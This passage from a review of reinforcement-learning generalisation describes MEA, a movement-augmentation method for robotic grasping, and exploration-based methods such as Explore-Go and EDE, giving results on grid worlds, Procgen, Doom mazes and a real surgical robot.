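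Earlier methods usually rotate the gripper and the object together by the same angle throughout a recording, so their relative position never changes. Lin and colleagues' method, MEA, alters each movement separately. In the block and drawer tasks, it shortens the movement by up to a quarter and turns it by a random angle. It then works backwards from the moment $H$ when contact begins to find where the gripper must have been. Write $p_t$ for the object's position relative to the gripper, $a_j$ for the recorded movements, $\bar a_j$ for the altered ones and $\Delta$ for the length of a full movement. The new relative position is

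$$\bar p_t = p_t + \Delta \sum_{j=t}^{H-1} (\bar a_j - a_j)$$

Suppose a gripper approaches a block in a straight line with three movements of 1 centimetre, so its distance from the block is 3, 2, 1 and then 0 centimetres. MEA might change the movements to 0.8, 1 and 0.9 centimetres. The distances then become 2.7, 1.9, 0.9 and 0. The new approach ends where the old one did, so the recorded grasp can follow unchanged. The reward also stays correct, because these tasks give a reward only for success at the end.

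Lin and colleagues tested MEA on pulling a block, picking one up and opening a drawer, with two demonstrations per task and four runs per method. They report that it improved success rates by about 25, 45 and 40 per cent over the same learning algorithm without it, and matched earlier results that needed 80 demonstrations. The agents with MEA also used a new way of turning the camera's data into an image. Agents with the new images alone started to improve sooner than the original method but ended up about level with it, so the images can't explain the final scores.

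In a simulated surgical task, where a robot grasps a needle, block or rod, MEA succeeded about 50 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations, compared with 10 per cent without it. The researchers then moved the trained controllers to a real surgical robot and made 20 attempts with each:

| Controller | Demonstrations | Training time | Needle grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without MEA | 1,000 | 116 hours | 14 of 20 |
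| Without MEA | 10 | 46 hours | 3 of 20 |
| With MEA | 10 | 48 hours | 14 of 20 |

The difference between 3 and 14 successes is unlikely to be luck, but 20 attempts are too few to show that MEA fully replaces the other 990 demonstrations. The researchers moved the needle and the gripper before each attempt, so the controller can't have relied on one fixed position. However, the simulated tasks also varied these positions during training, so this doesn't test the agent on positions withheld from training.

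MEA requires the program to predict exactly what each movement does before contact. Lin and colleagues don't know how to extend it to environments with random outcomes. They also expect that longer tasks, in which the gripper repeatedly touches and releases things, will need more phases than their present scheme allows.

### What an agent can reach in its training levels

All these methods require someone to know which parts of a transition can change independently. Exploration does not, because the environment produces every step. But an exploring agent can only visit states in its training levels. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training.

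Four Rooms is a grid world in which doorways connect four rooms and the agent has to find a goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It can walk to any cell of a training level, so it can reach new starting points in that level. But it can't move a doorway or the goal, so no amount of exploration will take it to a level with new doorways.

An agent can handle new starting points in a familiar level by memory alone. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this with tabular Q-learning on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent always started training in one corner, four moves from the goal, and was tested from another corner, eight moves away. An agent that explored through occasional random actions solved the training task but often did badly from the new corner. A second agent received a bonus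 for actions it had rarely tried, much like the bonus that Raileanu and colleagues' bandit gives to rarely chosen augmentations. This agent also reliably found the best route from the new corner. It had filled in more of its table, but it still relied on memorised positions, like the agent on the small grid.

Exploration also helps in levels the agent cannot reach during training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN from 40 starting states in Four Rooms and varied how long it kept taking random actions. Agents that explored longer scored about the same in training but better from new starting states and on levels with new doorways. When one group of agents stopped exploring halfway through a longer run, their test scores began to fall as repetitive experience filled the replay buffer. Sampling evenly across the distinct state-action pairs in the buffer prevented this decline.

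### How exploration can act as augmentation

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a cross-shaped world that has the goal at its centre. In each of the four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour. Moving sideways off the end of an arm takes the agent to the end of the next one, so it can reach every arm in every level.

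An agent that has learned the shortest routes sees each background colour with only one action. In the level where it starts at the top, for example, it always moves down, so it can choose its action from the colour alone. Over all reachable states, however, each colour appears in all four arms, and each arm has a different correct action, so colour doesn't predict the correct action. The states in the top arm then look like augmented copies of one another, with different background colours but the same correct action.

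PPO solved the four training levels perfectly but did not reliably cope with a new white background. On average over 100 runs, agents that started each episode with up to eight random moves learned more slowly but did much better on the white background.

This is good evidence that exploration can remove a shortcut based on colour, but it is not evidence about shortcuts based on absolute position. The goal stays at the centre in every level, so the right action in each cell is always the same. An agent that had memorised one action per cell would get a perfect score on the white-background test.

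Four Rooms is a better test of position, because the doorways and the goal move. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 others, all with doorway arrangements absent from training. When they added a few random transitions to DQN's replay buffer, the training score hardly changed and the test score rose slightly, but the network's value estimates became less accurate on average.

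### Why wrong values limit the benefit

The values lose accuracy because DQN computes its targets from its own estimates. Suppose a random move takes the agent to a cell ten moves from the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value of that cell is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91, so the move that led there is worth about 0.90. But if the agent has never followed the route from that cell, the network's highest estimate there might be only 0.3, which makes the target for the move 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.30.

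In a similar picture from another level, the agent may have learned the route and have a correct target of 0.90. To fit both targets, the network has to use some difference between the two pictures, such as the position of an irrelevant doorway. The random move has broken up one misleading pattern but introduced another, which again pushes the network to memorise layouts.

Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, lets the agent continue from the unusual cell and find the goal. At the start of each training episode, a separate policy explores for a random number of steps between 0 and a maximum $K$, ignoring the reward. The main agent then takes over as if the episode had just begun. It trains only on what follows, so it learns routes from many more starting points and can correct its value estimates along the way. Because the method changes only where episodes effectively start, it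 also works with PPO.

With $K = 50$, Explore-Go clearly improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO in Four Rooms, over 20 runs each. Exploration steps counted towards the total number of steps in these comparisons, so the Explore-Go agents trained on less experience than the ordinary ones. When the researchers added the exploration steps to DQN's buffer, its value estimates became less accurate and its test score fell. Random transitions had helped ordinary DQN, but Explore-Go already covered many of the same states, so the extra steps presumably added more errors than useful variety.

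### More exploration or better values

Jiang and colleagues take a different approach in their method, EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), which keeps exploring throughout training. It trains several copies of the network's final layers and measures how much their value estimates disagree. Disagreement suggests that more experience would help, so the agent favours actions with a high value of

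$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$$

where $\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ measures the disagreement and $\varphi$ sets the weight of exploration. The method separates this from uncertainty that more data can't remove, such as not knowing which level the agent is in. Several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, each with a different weight on exploration, a technique called temporally equalised exploration, or TEE.

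On Procgen, EDE reached almost three times the median test score of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. TEE alone helped less than the measure of disagreement alone, and the two together worked best. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent in a new level often reaches states that a good policy rarely visits in training, and that the agent can learn to recover from them by exploring during training. Exploration is therefore a plausible remedy for agents that get stuck after one mistake, which Ghosh and colleagues identified as a cause of low test scores.

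Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with TEE in Four Rooms. DQN tried more of the possible state-action pairs with TEE than with Explore-Go, but its values were less accurate and it did worse on the test levels. Giving DQN a much larger exploration bonus had a similar result. The number of states an agent visits is therefore a poor guide to how well it will generalise.

The comparison doesn't show that Explore-Go is better than EDE, because it leaves out EDE's ensemble, which contributed more than TEE on Procgen. Explore-Go and TEE also differ in more than the accuracy of their value estimates. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between covering more states and estimating values well.

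### Results beyond Four Rooms

Weltevrede and colleagues also tested Explore-Go in *My Way Home*, a first-person maze built on the game *Doom*. They trained agents with the goal in one of 4 places and tested them with 14 possible places. Explore-Go significantly improved the test score, while training scores were similar. The agent could not move the goal during an episode, so exploration did not show it the goal in new places.

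On two DeepMind tasks, Finger Turn and Reacher, Explore-Go had a slight advantage when agents received joint positions and other measurements directly, but this may have been due to chance. When agents learned from randomly cropped images, Explore-Go clearly improved generalisation in Finger Turn but less clearly in Reacher. The Finger Turn result suggests that exploration can help in ways that image augmentation doesn't.

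Results on Procgen were less encouraging. In *Explore-Go*, an earlier version of the work, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on 200 levels of each game, with up to 200 exploration steps per episode. Over five runs, they found no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go looked better in *Bigfish*, *Plunder* and *Starpilot* and slightly worse in *Chaser* and *Ninja*. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the agent meets new situations even if it hardly explores. The researchers suspect that their exploration policy was too weak to reach interesting new states in the other games.

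The method can waste many steps if exploration is poor, and using it with PPO requires training a second agent to explore. Most of the successful tests also involve reaching a particular place or position. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the idea to extend to other kinds of task, but they leave this to future work, as well as finding out which exploration methods produce the most useful starting states.
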